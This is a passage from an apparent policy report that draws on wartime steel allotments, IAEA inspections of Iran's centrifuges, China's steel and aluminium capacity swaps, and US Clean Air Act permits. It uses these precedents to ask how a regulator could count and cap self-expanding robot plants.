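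In June the WPB added a scheme for ships, tanks and rubber plants in which every supplier learned which finished product each of its parts was for. The scheme was voluntary until it became compulsory in September. Five months later the paperwork had made the system unworkable, so the WPB abolished the special category and simplified the procedure. Robots contain far too many kinds of parts for a regulator to track them all this way, but tracking one or two might be manageable.

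### What could do the job of steel

War production took 40 per cent of American output in 1943, and most of it went to a few government buyers, so allotments could follow those buyers' contracts from firm to firm. A robot authority would lack this advantage, because a plant that builds robots for its own use signs no contracts for them. The plant would need an allotment for every robot it kept, as well as for those it sold.

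The WPB also had legal force and public support. *Defensive War* reports that enforcement was not a serious problem, partly because most industrialists wanted to help and an independent appeals board heard complaints. Owners in peacetime would have less reason to cooperate with a limit on their profits. When the government revived the plan during the Korean War, Time reported that it would cover metal for defence production and leave civilian firms to compete for the rest. Firms could evade a robot budget that left out so many buyers, because those buyers could resell what they bought.

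Building the administration took almost four years, from August 1939 to May 1943, according to *Industrial Mobilization*. A plant that doubled every year would grow about thirteenfold in that time. An authority that already had staff and rules could move faster.

A steel budget would be a poor way to limit robots. If each robot contained 50 kilograms of steel, 10,000 robots would need 500 tonnes, which American mills produced in about five minutes in late 1943. The budget would have more effect on a plant's buildings and heavy machinery, although those would also be hard to notice among a country's other construction.

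Precision reducers would be a better choice, and advanced chips for the computers that direct the robots might be too. Machine tools might be the most useful addition, since an operator would need them to equip new plants and to start making its own reducers. The WPB was scheduling machine tool deliveries before the winter of 1942.

The War Production Board could give orders directly to American mills, but rationing reducers, chips and machine tools would require action by several governments. Rationing would leave owners free to choose which plants to expand, unlike China's caps on finished steel and aluminium capacity. Once a plant made these rationed goods itself, an authority would have to ration them inside the plant.

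## Counting uranium and centrifuges in Iran

Iran builds its own centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so foreign suppliers could not limit their number by refusing to sell them. From January 2016 until February 2021, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, therefore visited the workshops and counted Iran's uranium, its centrifuges and the parts for building more. These inspections are the strongest precedent for auditing machines that create productive capacity, although the arrangement has since broken down almost completely.

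### How inspectors balance the books

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check that they are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. The agency's basic tool is a ledger much like the one for robots, with a separate account for each "material balance area", which may be a whole plant or one part of it. The operator measures everything that enters or leaves the area, and from time to time measures everything inside it. Inspectors check the figures. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the equation that connects them:

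unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If the area contains only separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the answer should be zero, and anything else means a mistake or a theft. The operator has to weigh and sample powders, liquids and gases, and every measurement is slightly wrong, so the answer for these materials is rarely zero even when everybody is honest.

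Inspectors therefore need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for waste. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For uranium it depends on the content of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors use, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) or 75 kg in less enriched material.

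Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 500 kg. It extracts another 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 580 kg at the final count:

500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 580 = 20 kg unaccounted for

The missing 20 kg would be two and a half significant quantities. But the IAEA expects a standard measurement error of about 1 per cent at such plants, or 80 kg on the 8,000 kg extracted. Even if nobody took anything, the accounts would be off by 20 kg or more in about four years out of five. The operator could therefore take enough plutonium for two bombs and the balance would still look normal. At a plant handling only 100 kg a year, the error would be about 1 kg and a loss of 8 kg would be obvious.

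Counting the material every month would help. The plant would extract about 670 kg between counts, with an error of about 7 kg, slightly less than a significant quantity. A thief could still take 2 kg a month, so inspectors can also add up the differences over many months. Measurement errors in both directions partly cancel, which makes repeated thefts easier to detect. The method works less well if the errors always go the same way, for example because someone has set a scale wrongly.

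Robots are counted one by one, so weighing error cannot explain why an auditor finds 415 when the ledger lists 440. A pile of broken frames and motors is much harder to count than a row of working robots. Scrap is also harder to measure at nuclear sites. The IAEA expects an error of only 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant, but 4 per cent at a scrap store and 25 per cent at a waste store. Its list of ways to hide a theft includes overstating how much the plant has thrown away.

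The agency also sets timeliness goals, which determine how soon inspectors should notice a sudden loss. These goals depend on how long it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Timeliness goals for a robot plant would similarly depend on its doubling time.

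Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal on a storeroom shows whether anyone has opened the door, and a camera records who brought what in or out. If the seal is intact and the recording is complete, the last count is still valid and inspectors do not have to repeat it. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

### Why counting uranium was not enough

The main problem in Iran was that a country could keep perfect accounts of its uranium while building up the capacity to enrich it quickly. Measurement error was a lesser problem. An enrichment plant would have to take in more than 5,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year before a 0.2 per cent error reached 75 kg of uranium-235, and Iran's plants were far smaller.

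A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving more uranium-235 near the centre. Each machine raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so engineers connect many in a "cascade". With more centrifuges, a country can turn reactor fuel into bomb material sooner, perhaps between two inspections. It could also run some at a secret site on uranium that was never in the accounts.

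The nuclear deal that Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China therefore limited the machines as well as the material. The terms below are from the deal's technical annex, *Annex I*, as published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). The periods they set ran from January 2016.

| Subject | Limit or monitoring | Duration |
|---|---|---|
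| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of an early type, the IR-1, at the Natanz plant | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use | 15 years |
| Places where Iran could enrich | Natanz only, with no nuclear material at the Fordow plant | 15 years |
| Rotor tubes and bellows | Inspectors count and number all of them and keep them under surveillance | 20 years |
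| Uranium ore concentrate | Inspectors check that all of it goes to a conversion plant | 25 years |

The 300 kg limit on Iran's stock of uranium hexafluoride was strict. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the hexafluoride's weight, so 300 kg contains roughly 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity. Even if Iran had diverted its whole permitted stock, it would have needed much more uranium to make a bomb.

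The rules on rotor tubes and bellows are the most relevant to self-expanding production. A rotor tube is the thin cylinder that spins inside a centrifuge, and bellows are the flexible joints between sections of some rotors. Iran had to give inspectors a list of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges, and report every change. It also had to declare the machines that shape metal tubes or wind carbon fibre into them, and let the IAEA monitor these machines continuously. Inspectors could follow the uranium, the machines that enriched it and the tools that made those machines. An equivalent system at a robot plant would count the goods it sells, its robots, and the machine tools that make reducers for new robots.

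Repairs needed a separate rule, because a country that may replace broken machines can exaggerate how many have broken. Iran had to use its surplus IR-1 centrifuges as spares, one for each failure, and the IAEA confirmed that a machine had failed before Iran removed it. If the stock of spares fell to 500 or fewer, Iran could make new ones at the average monthly rate of failures, as long as the stock never exceeded 500. An authority could apply this rule to robots almost unchanged. If a plant had a ceiling of 10,000 robots and each lasted ten years, its operator could build about 1,000 replacements a year, provided that an inspector confirmed each failure.

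The deal also let Iran prepare to expand enrichment before it was allowed to do so. After eight years, Iran could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, but without rotors until the end of the tenth year. A centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without a rotor. A regulator could likewise let an operator assemble robots before granting it a permit, but withhold their control modules until then.

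The cap on centrifuges would have ended in January 2026, but inspectors would have kept counting rotors until 2036 and could have warned other governments if Iran had started to expand quickly. That was reasonable for a country whose workshops grew slowly. A robot plant that doubled every year after its cap ended would be about a thousand times as large ten years later, so a warning would be useful only if someone could still order the plant to stop.

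Inspectors could visit the Natanz buildings every day if they asked. The procedure for undeclared sites was slower. The IAEA first had to explain its suspicions and ask Iran for clarification, and the deal set no deadline for this step. Once the IAEA requested access, it and Iran had 14 days to agree, a commission of the deal's members had up to 7 more to advise, and Iran had 3 to comply. The operator of a hidden robot plant could use a 24-day delay to move the robots, which are easier to remove from a building than traces of uranium.

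### How inspectors lost access

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began dropping its commitments one at a time. Until then inspectors had monitored all of them as agreed, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report to the agency's governing board. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal altogether. Inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops and to the data from their surveillance equipment there, and in June 2022 Iran removed that equipment.

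Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, because the NPT required it. They last checked Fordow on 10 June 2025 but had not checked centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021. For more than four years, they could count the centrifuges Iran had installed but not the ones it was making. By June 2025 Iran had installed over 20,000, about four times as many as the deal had allowed it to use for enriching uranium.

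The stock of enriched uranium had grown even more. The IAEA estimated it at 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025, nearly 50 times the deal's limit. That included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* also says this material would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors knew these amounts quite accurately because they were still visiting the plants, but that did not stop the stock from growing.

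Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also hit buildings at three centrifuge workshops, in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement ten weeks later.

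Iran let inspectors into most of its undamaged sites until 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, reported that the agency could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stock, or say how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it was making more. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) criticised the agency for not describing the condition of known workshops such as Karaj, which was attacked again during the 2026 war.

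The position had not improved by November. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the latest quarter. They still did not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to see it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. Under a rule that Iran stopped applying in 2021, it would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it. Such early notice would be even more valuable for robot plants, because a regulator could learn of a site before it contained any robots.

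Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep its data confidential. The fear is understandable, because an attacker could use a list of workshops to choose targets. But it does not explain why Iran stopped inspections of those workshops four years before anyone bombed them. A likelier reason is that the United States had left the deal and restored its sanctions, so Iran was getting much less in return.

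The IAEA cannot force a country to admit inspectors. In September 2026 its board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and since both can veto the council's decisions, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action there as unlikely. A similar report in 2006 led to sanctions. Equally clear findings can therefore have different results, depending on whether the great powers agree.

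### Why the record of centrifuges cannot be restored

In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency regards that gap as urgent. In 2025 it reported that it "will not be able to restore" the record of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and it regards the gap there as permanent.

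Inspectors have a good estimate of how much uranium Iran had on 13 June 2025. The IAEA believes much of the most enriched material is in tunnels at Isfahan. If Iran let inspectors in, they could measure what is there and compare it with the estimate. Some of the uranium might be missing or buried, but inspectors would know how much to look for.

Inspectors have no such total for centrifuges. They need a figure for additions to complete the equation, and nobody outside Iran saw how many rotors the workshops made after February 2021. Inspectors could count every centrifuge that Iran showed them without learning whether it had others. New cameras would record new production but not what had left the workshops earlier.

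Inspectors could narrow the range by examining production records, purchases of special steel and carbon fibre, and wear on the machines that shape the rotor tubes, and by interviewing workers. But Iran holds most of that evidence and could falsify some of it. Purchases would give only an upper limit on the number of rotors made. Failures add more doubt, because the agency has not confirmed since 2021 that any missing centrifuge broke.

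The bombing made the count harder still. Iran could say that missing parts were in the two buildings destroyed at Karaj, and inspectors would have little chance of disproving it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the IAEA when the strikes began that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material, and promised to explain them later. If Iran moved rotors to a new site, even an honest count of the old workshops would miss them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies the Pickaxe Mountain tunnel complex as a place where Iran could rebuild the whole process, from making centrifuge parts to enriching uranium.

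Satellite pictures showed the IAEA activity at the damaged Natanz and Fordow plants early in 2026, but the agency could not tell what it was for, as WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported. Such pictures would not identify a workshop for centrifuge rotors either, because it needs little space and looks like any other workshop from above.

A gap in the record of a self-expanding plant would be worse, because the possible error would compound. A workshop that can make at most 200 rotors a month could have made up to 10,400 in 52 months without inspectors, roughly the time between February 2021 and the strikes. A plant that starts with 1,000 robots and can double that number every year could have about 20,000 after the same period. Another year would add 2,400 rotors to the workshop's maximum and about 20,000 robots to the plant's. Even a few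 months without records could leave inspectors with a range too wide to be useful.

The 2015 deal let the IAEA collect measurements automatically, but sent them to the agency's working space inside each Iranian site. An authority over robot plants should copy recordings to its own premises as they are made, so that an operator who expelled inspectors could not also withhold the earlier recordings. It could also require a plant to stop building robots if the cameras were off for more than a few days. Operators would complain about stoppages caused by faulty cameras, but spare cameras are cheap.

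### Uranium and robots compared

Iran's nuclear programme was fairly easy to account for because almost everything in it began with uranium. Uranium has few civilian uses outside reactors, and all the ore concentrate had to pass through a conversion plant. In 2026 the country had 22 declared nuclear facilities, some of them unfinished or very small. Robot plants would start from steel, copper and plastic, which millions of firms buy and which do not all pass through a single plant. An authority therefore could not track these materials from their source and would have to begin with more specialised parts.

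Reducers are the closest equivalent to rotor tubes, because robots need them and ordinary workshops cannot easily make them. But inspectors in Iran had to keep track of parts for tens of thousands of centrifuges, while the world's factories make about 17 million precision reducers a year by Epoch's figures. Most go into ordinary robot arms and other machinery, so finding reducers at an undeclared site would be much less suspicious than finding a rotor tube. Numbering and watching the grinding machines that make reducers, as inspectors did with the machines that made rotor tubes, would be more practical because there are far fewer of these machines than reducers.

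Hidden robot plants would also be harder to recognise than hidden nuclear sites. Inspectors at nuclear sites can wipe surfaces and test for tiny particles of enriched uranium, which are difficult to remove completely. A robot plant leaves no comparable trace, and it releases no equivalent of the banned gases that scientists can measure in the air. It needs electricity, deliveries and a fairly large building, but these would not distinguish it from an ordinary factory, such as one that makes furniture.

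Nuclear inspectors also know what they are trying to prevent. The significant quantity is based on physics, even if governments argue about the exact number. Nobody can calculate how many hidden robots are dangerous, so the authority would have to choose a number for the hidden-capacity formula, and companies would dispute it. The critical stock in Zaccone and colleagues' model, below which robots could not sustain their own numbers, might eventually provide a firmer basis.

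The cost of inspections like these could be small compared with a robot plant's sales. The IAEA estimated that the extra monitoring under the deal, together with inspections under the wider rights Iran had accepted, would cost €10.4 million a year. That is about €470,000 for each of Iran's 22 facilities, excluding ordinary NPT inspections. If inspecting a robot plant cost the same, and the plant made 10,000 robots a year and sold them at $30,000 each, inspections would cost about 0.2 per cent of its sales. Finding enough inspectors would probably be harder than paying for them. The deal called for between 130 and 150 people cleared to inspect Iran alone, and a thousand robot plants would need several times as many, even at one inspector per plant.

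Access matters more than any of these technical differences. Steinhauser, an expert interviewed by the German broadcaster DW, argued that inspectors with full access could tell with great certainty whether a country's nuclear programme was civilian or military. Iran's record supports this. Inspectors knew its uranium stock well while they could visit, and they lost track of its centrifuges as soon as they could not enter the workshops.

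A national authority over robot plants would have an advantage here, because it could send police to a factory that shut out its inspectors, without needing a vote in Vienna or the agreement of Russia and China. The authority would lose much of that advantage if the government owned the plants or wanted them to grow as fast as possible, since the inspectors would then be working for the same people as the operator.

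## China's limits on steel and aluminium capacity

China's government has tried for more than a decade to stop steel and aluminium companies from building too many factories, which it can inspect without a treaty. Its ceiling on aluminium capacity has held to within a few per cent. The steel rules have worked less well, partly because companies got credit for closing furnaces that were already idle, and partly because the official figures left out a large illegal industry.

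Both industries had grown quickly. According to Home's *As China nears peak aluminium production, what next?* (2025), China's aluminium output rose from 4 million tonnes in 2004 to 43 million in 2024, doubling about every six years. *Circular Economy Solutions for China's Steel Industry*, from the American think tank CSIS, attributes part of the steel surplus to the government's enormous stimulus programme during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. The steel rules date from 2014 and were also meant to reduce severe air pollution, according to *Can China's new steel capacity rules accelerate its green transition?*, an analysis from CREA, a research centre on energy and clean air.

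### How a company swaps old furnaces for new ones

Under "capacity replacement", a steel company may build a new furnace only if it retires old capacity, either its own or another firm's. The table shows how many tonnes of yearly capacity a company has had to retire for each tonne it adds.

| Rules | Most polluted regions | Rest of China |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.25 | 1 |
| January 2018 | 1.25 | more than 1 |
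| June 2021 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| May 2026 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In 2018 the stricter ratio covered Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and nine cities in Guangdong, according to SMM's *China releases steel capacity swap policy*. The 2021 rules added Anhui and parts of Shanxi, Shaanxi, Shandong and Henan.

Officials need a way to decide how many tonnes a furnace is worth. The industry ministry's 2021 rules, *钢铁行业产能置换实施办法*, contain a table that converts size into tonnes. A blast furnace, which turns ore into liquid iron, counts as 1 million tonnes a year if it holds 1,000 cubic metres, and as 500,000 tonnes if it holds 420. At a ratio of 1.5, a company that wants the larger furnace has to retire three of the smaller ones:

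1,000,000 × 1.5 = 1,500,000 = 3 × 500,000

Its registered ironmaking capacity falls by 500,000 tonnes. The company also needs a converter, the vessel that turns iron into steel, which requires a separate swap. It could build an 80-tonne converter, which counts as 1 million tonnes a year, by retiring two 50-tonne converters that count as 760,000 tonnes each.

The province publishes the plan for at least 20 working days so that anyone can object. Before the new furnace starts, the owner of the old ones has to dismantle them so that they cannot run again. If a company could start the new furnace first, it would have both sets until it dismantled the old ones. Some projects had to retire only as much capacity as they added, including most replacements of converters by electric arc furnaces, which mainly melt scrap and burn much less coal.

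### Idle furnaces and traded quotas

On paper, the swaps reduced capacity. From 2016 to 2024, companies announced plans to build about 430 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity and retire about 470 million, according to Zhang Longqiang, head of a metallurgical standards institute, in Economic Daily's *钢铁行业产能置换重启 按下减量提质加速键* (2026). They therefore planned to retire only about 1.1 tonnes for each tonne they added, well below the headline ratios. The net cut of 40 million tonnes equals about 4 per cent of a year's output, and Zhang said the surplus had not fundamentally changed.

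The real cut was probably smaller. CREA found that some projects retired plants that companies had underused or left idle for years. Jing writes in *Pause on steel projects shows challenges of China’s green transition* that new equipment often made more steel than old equipment with the same registered capacity. In the example above, the three small furnaces might have been making only 900,000 tonnes of iron a year. If the new furnace made 10 per cent more than its official rating, output would rise to 1.1 million tonnes while registered capacity fell by a third.

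A swap raises output whenever:

p > k·u

Here k is the swap ratio, u is the share of registered capacity that the old furnaces were using, and p is the new furnace's output divided by its rated capacity. With k at 1.5 and p at 1.1, output rises if the old furnaces were using less than 73 per cent of their registered capacity. If they were idle, output rises at any swap ratio.

Companies also traded quotas that gave them the right to build. China Policy's *new steel rules sunset capacity trading, push consolidation* reports that Xiao Bangguo, who directs a metallurgical planning institute, said companies split up quotas, moved them between projects and held them unused for long periods. Trading can be useful because it lets an efficient mill pay an inefficient one to close, but a quota is harder to trace to a real furnace after it has changed hands several times.

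Local governments approved swaps and checked the dismantling, but they had little reason to look closely. CREA notes that they often cared more about investment and jobs than about permanently closing capacity. The ministry carried out spot checks, but Jing lists lax supervision, weak penalties, poor disclosure and mistakes in local estimates of capacity among the policy's problems.

### The pause and the 2026 rules

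On 23 August 2024 the ministry stopped accepting new steel swaps while it rewrote the rules. It had done the same once before, for about a year and a half. A pause is easy to announce and hard to evade through accounting, but it blocks improvements. During the first pause, some companies could not replace old equipment in time to meet new pollution limits. The second prevented mills from switching to electric arc furnaces through new swaps. Neither pause cancelled earlier approvals, and in 2026 many companies still held approved plans for furnaces they had not started to build.

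The rules of 18 May 2026 ended the pause and addressed most of the known loopholes. *提升产能治理精准化水平，加快促进钢铁行业减量提质* (2026), the ministry's explanation, says that the capacity of long-idle "zombie" companies cannot count towards a swap. A plan lapses if construction has not begun within 24 months. After a two-year transition, companies will no longer be able to trade capacity and will be able to combine it only by merging. Merged companies get a lower ratio of 1.25, so the ministry excluded firms that split up in order to merge again.

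Provinces must now check every year whether companies have carried out their plans, but the companies they inspect still pay local taxes. It is too early to judge the results. Nearly a month after the rules took effect, CREA found no entirely new swap plans, probably because steel profits were so low that few companies wanted to build.

### The steel mills missing from the statistics

The swap system covered only furnaces that officials knew about. For years, small mills had melted scrap in induction furnaces, which heat metal with an electric coil. They are cheap and fit in a shed, but they remove few impurities, so the steel was often too weak for the buildings it was used in. China had long banned the practice, and most of the output never entered official statistics.

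In late 2016, investigators from Beijing exposed a mill of this kind in Jiangsu province, and the government ordered every province to close all such mills by the end of June 2017. Central inspection teams toured the provinces, and local authorities had to remove the transformers as well as the furnaces so that owners could not restart production. Officials put the closed capacity at about 140 million tonnes a year, more than three times the net cut from eight years of announced swaps. The mills had produced less than that, but estimates of their output vary because nobody had recorded it.

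Scrap provided some of the best outside evidence. After the closures, China exported more than 2 million tonnes of surplus scrap in 2017, compared with almost none the year before. Official steel output also rose that year, partly because the illegal mills' customers switched to legal mills, whose production statisticians did count. The official series therefore showed the industry growing during its largest closure. Purchases of reducers could similarly expose an unregistered robot plant.

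The 2021 rules prohibited companies from using illegal induction capacity in swaps. Otherwise, an owner could have built an illegal furnace and later exchanged it for a legal one. The ministry still regards induction furnaces as a risk. Stainless steel mills may use them to melt alloys, but the 2026 rules limit their number and size to what each mill needs, so that companies cannot use them to make extra steel.

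### Output and exports

Capacity swaps did not stop steel output from growing. In Hebei, which made 21 per cent of China's steel in 2023, the number of steel companies fell from 123 in 2011 to 39 in 2024. Yet Jing found that the province's production kept rising under the swap rules and began to fall only in 2021, when officials limited output directly. The central government ordered national output cuts in 2021 and 2022 and planned more, according to *稳增长工作方案出台，钢铁行业会好转吗？* (S&P's Chinese ratings business, 2025). Companies have a harder time using idle furnaces to evade output limits, because officials count the steel that leaves the mill.

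China produced 500 million tonnes of steel in the first half of 2026, 3 per cent less than a year earlier, according to *“十五五”时期钢铁行业将大力推进数智转型工程* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). The rules may explain little of this fall. OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects* estimates that world steel demand has fallen for four years in a row, and forecasts a long decline in Chinese demand.

Exports rose to record levels as demand at home weakened. Since January 2026 companies have needed a licence to export some steel products, under Announcement No. 79 of 2025 from the commerce ministry and the customs service. Applicants have to show a sales contract and a quality certificate, but the announcement sets no limit on tonnage.

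### The aluminium ceiling

In 2017 so many Chinese companies were building aluminium smelters that they strained the country's power system. The government set a ceiling of 45 million tonnes a year on smelting capacity. By the end of the year it had halted 5.37 million tonnes of "illegal" capacity and 6.19 million tonnes of "non-compliant" capacity, according to Reuters' *Capped at home, China extends its aluminium dominance abroad* (2026). Together these equalled about a quarter of the ceiling. Companies could then build a new smelter only if they closed an old one of the same capacity.

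For several years the ceiling left plenty of room, and output grew every year from 2019 to 2025, when it reached about 45 million tonnes. The ceiling was first seriously tested in 2026, when every smelter had a reason to produce more. War had cut production in the Gulf, aluminium prices were high, and alumina, the main raw material, was cheap because the government had not capped it. China made 38.85 million tonnes in the first ten months and was on course for more than 46 million for the year, according to 凤凰网's *中国今年原铝产量有望超4600万吨 创历史新高* (2026). That would be 2 or 3 per cent above the ceiling, a small overshoot for an industry that used to double every six years.

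Electricity is a large part of the explanation. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 13,500 kilowatt-hours, so a smelter with a capacity of 480,000 tonnes a year continuously draws about 740 megawatts, as much as a large coal-fired unit produces. The owner could not hide that much demand from the power company. Melting the same weight of scrap steel a year in induction furnaces takes only about 33 megawatts, and the illegal mills spread their demand over hundreds of sites. Aluminium plants are also large enough to count easily, since 94 smelters of that size would reach the capacity ceiling.

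Wood Mackenzie's *Will Southeast Asia become the next Chinese aluminium production hub?* describes limits on energy use as the government's other powerful tool for controlling aluminium, besides the capacity quota. A smelter with its own power station is less exposed to the grid operator, but an analyst quoted by S&P Global in 2023 said that approval for such coal-fired stations was becoming harder to get. Capacity quotas were also expensive, which suggests that companies believed the government would enforce the ceiling.

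Robots resemble the illegal steel mills more than the smelters in this respect. If a working robot draws 500 watts on average, 10,000 of them need 5 megawatts. A power company would see nothing unusual in a factory using that much. Furnaces and metalworking machines would add to the total, but an operator could put them on other sites.

### Smelters abroad

Chinese companies that could not expand at home began building smelters elsewhere, mainly in Indonesia. The steel and nickel group Tsingshan and its partner Huafon opened the 480,000-tonne Hua Chin smelter there in 2025, in an industrial park that already had power and transport for processing nickel. A second Tsingshan venture shipped its first aluminium to the United States in March 2026. Indonesia exported 414,600 tonnes of aluminium in the first ten months of 2025, 71 per cent more than a year earlier, with 46 per cent going to China,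 according to Argus' *Asean aluminium output to reach 2.7mn t*.

S&P Global reported in 2026 that market sources expected Indonesian capacity to reach 7.6 million tonnes a year within two years, about a sixth of China's ceiling. But Liu Defei, a veteran analyst quoted in *Chinese tycoons are turning Indonesia into an aluminum giant*, said many people in the market believed most of the planned smelters would never be built, because safe and affordable power was hard to secure. Chinese companies are also planning smelters in Kazakhstan, including one with a capacity of 2.4 million tonnes.

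Reuters describes the ceiling as a constraint that Chinese producers had accepted before they invested abroad, though Indonesia's ready industrial parks and growing regional demand also encouraged the move. This gives some support to Binder's view that growth will move to places that permit it, but the shift can be slow. Eight years after China set its ceiling, the country still made about 60 per cent of the world's aluminium, and the new smelters abroad were small by comparison.

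Equipment retired under a capacity limit can be moved abroad instead of scrapped. A Chinese consortium built the 120,000-tonne first stage of a smelter in Angola with equipment from China. According to Reuters, the equipment probably came from an old smelter that its owner had closed to make room for a new one. China's total capacity stayed the same while the world's rose. Robots reported as scrapped could likewise be sent to a plant abroad.

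### Capacity that grows without new machines

Smelters exceeded the aluminium ceiling mostly by getting more metal out of approved equipment. A smelter makes aluminium by passing electric current through rows of large pots. Raising the current by 3 per cent produces about 3 per cent more aluminium without any new pots. Reuters quotes the consultancy AZ Global as saying that smelter capacity "is not an immutable physical limit".

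The steel table has the same weakness. It rates a 420-cubic-metre blast furnace at about 1,190 tonnes of iron a year for each cubic metre, but a 5,800-cubic-metre furnace at about 800. If the larger furnace produced 1,000 tonnes per cubic metre, it would make 5.8 million tonnes a year, but its registered capacity would stay at 4.63 million. Regulators use size because an inspector can measure it and a company cannot easily dispute it. Actual output is a better guide to what a furnace can do, but it changes with demand, and a company can hold it down while inspectors are watching.

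These errors stayed tolerable because furnaces and smelters improve slowly. Robots could improve much faster, since a software update can make every robot in a plant more productive overnight. If a plant kept to a ceiling of 10,000 robots while better software let each one do 30 per cent more work every year, after three years it would do as much work as 22,000 of the original robots. If the operator then replaced the whole fleet under a 1.5 swap ratio, the reduction in robots would offset only about 18 months of that improvement.

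An authority could allow for this by counting each plant's machines and also re-rating the plant every year from its highest measured output. Operators would then have a reason to run their plants slowly during the measurement, so inspectors would have to compare the result with the parts and electricity each plant used during the rest of the year.

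## Permits for factory expansion under the US Clean Air Act

Many American factories need permission to emit more pollution, but not to make more steel or robots. Under New Source Review, which Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977, the owner of a large plant must get a permit before building or significantly expanding it. Unlike China's capacity swaps, the programme sets no national ceiling. Officials judge each project separately, and owners have argued with them about what counts as a project for nearly fifty years.

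### Who needs a permit

State agencies issue most of the permits, under plans approved by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Where the air meets federal standards, a new plant generally needs a permit if it has the potential to emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. For 28 kinds of plant, including steelworks and aluminium smelters, the threshold is 100 tons. The owner must install the best available pollution controls and show by computer modelling that the plant will not push the local air over the legal limits. The public can comment before the agency issues the permit. These conditions appear in *Complaint* (2026), filed by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, against the artificial intelligence company xAI.

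"Potential to emit" means what a plant would emit if it ran at full capacity all year, allowing only for limits that somebody can enforce. A furnace that emits 20 pounds of nitrogen oxides (NOx, a main cause of smog) an hour has a potential of:

20 × 8,760 hours ÷ 2,000 pounds per ton = 88 tons a year

A large existing plant needs a permit for a "major modification", which is a physical or operational change that significantly raises its emissions. An increase is significant at 40 tons a year for NOx and 10 tons a year for fine particles. Running longer hours or speeding up production does not by itself count as such a change.

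Suppose a machinery plant with the potential to emit 600 tons of NOx wants to add a furnace and rebuild an existing line to run faster. The owner first adds up the project's emission increases. If they reach 40 tons, the owner then does "netting", which means adding the plant's other increases over roughly the past five years and subtracting its reductions.

| Change at the plant | NOx, tons a year |
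|---|---|
| New furnace, at full potential | +88 |
| Rebuilt line, from 120 tons to 135 | +15 |
| **Increase from the project** | **103** |
| Boiler added three years ago | +20 |
| Kiln closed last year | −70 |
| **Net increase** | **53** |

Both totals are above 40 tons, so the plant needs a permit. If the owner also closed a boiler that emitted 20 tons a year, the net increase would fall to 33 tons and the project would not need one.

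To calculate past emissions, owners may pick the busiest 24 months of the past ten years, or of the past five for a power plant. The kiln's owner could therefore claim the 70-ton credit even if the kiln had been almost idle for years before it closed, much as idle Chinese furnaces counted towards new ones. But an owner cannot claim credit for a closure that an earlier permit relied on.

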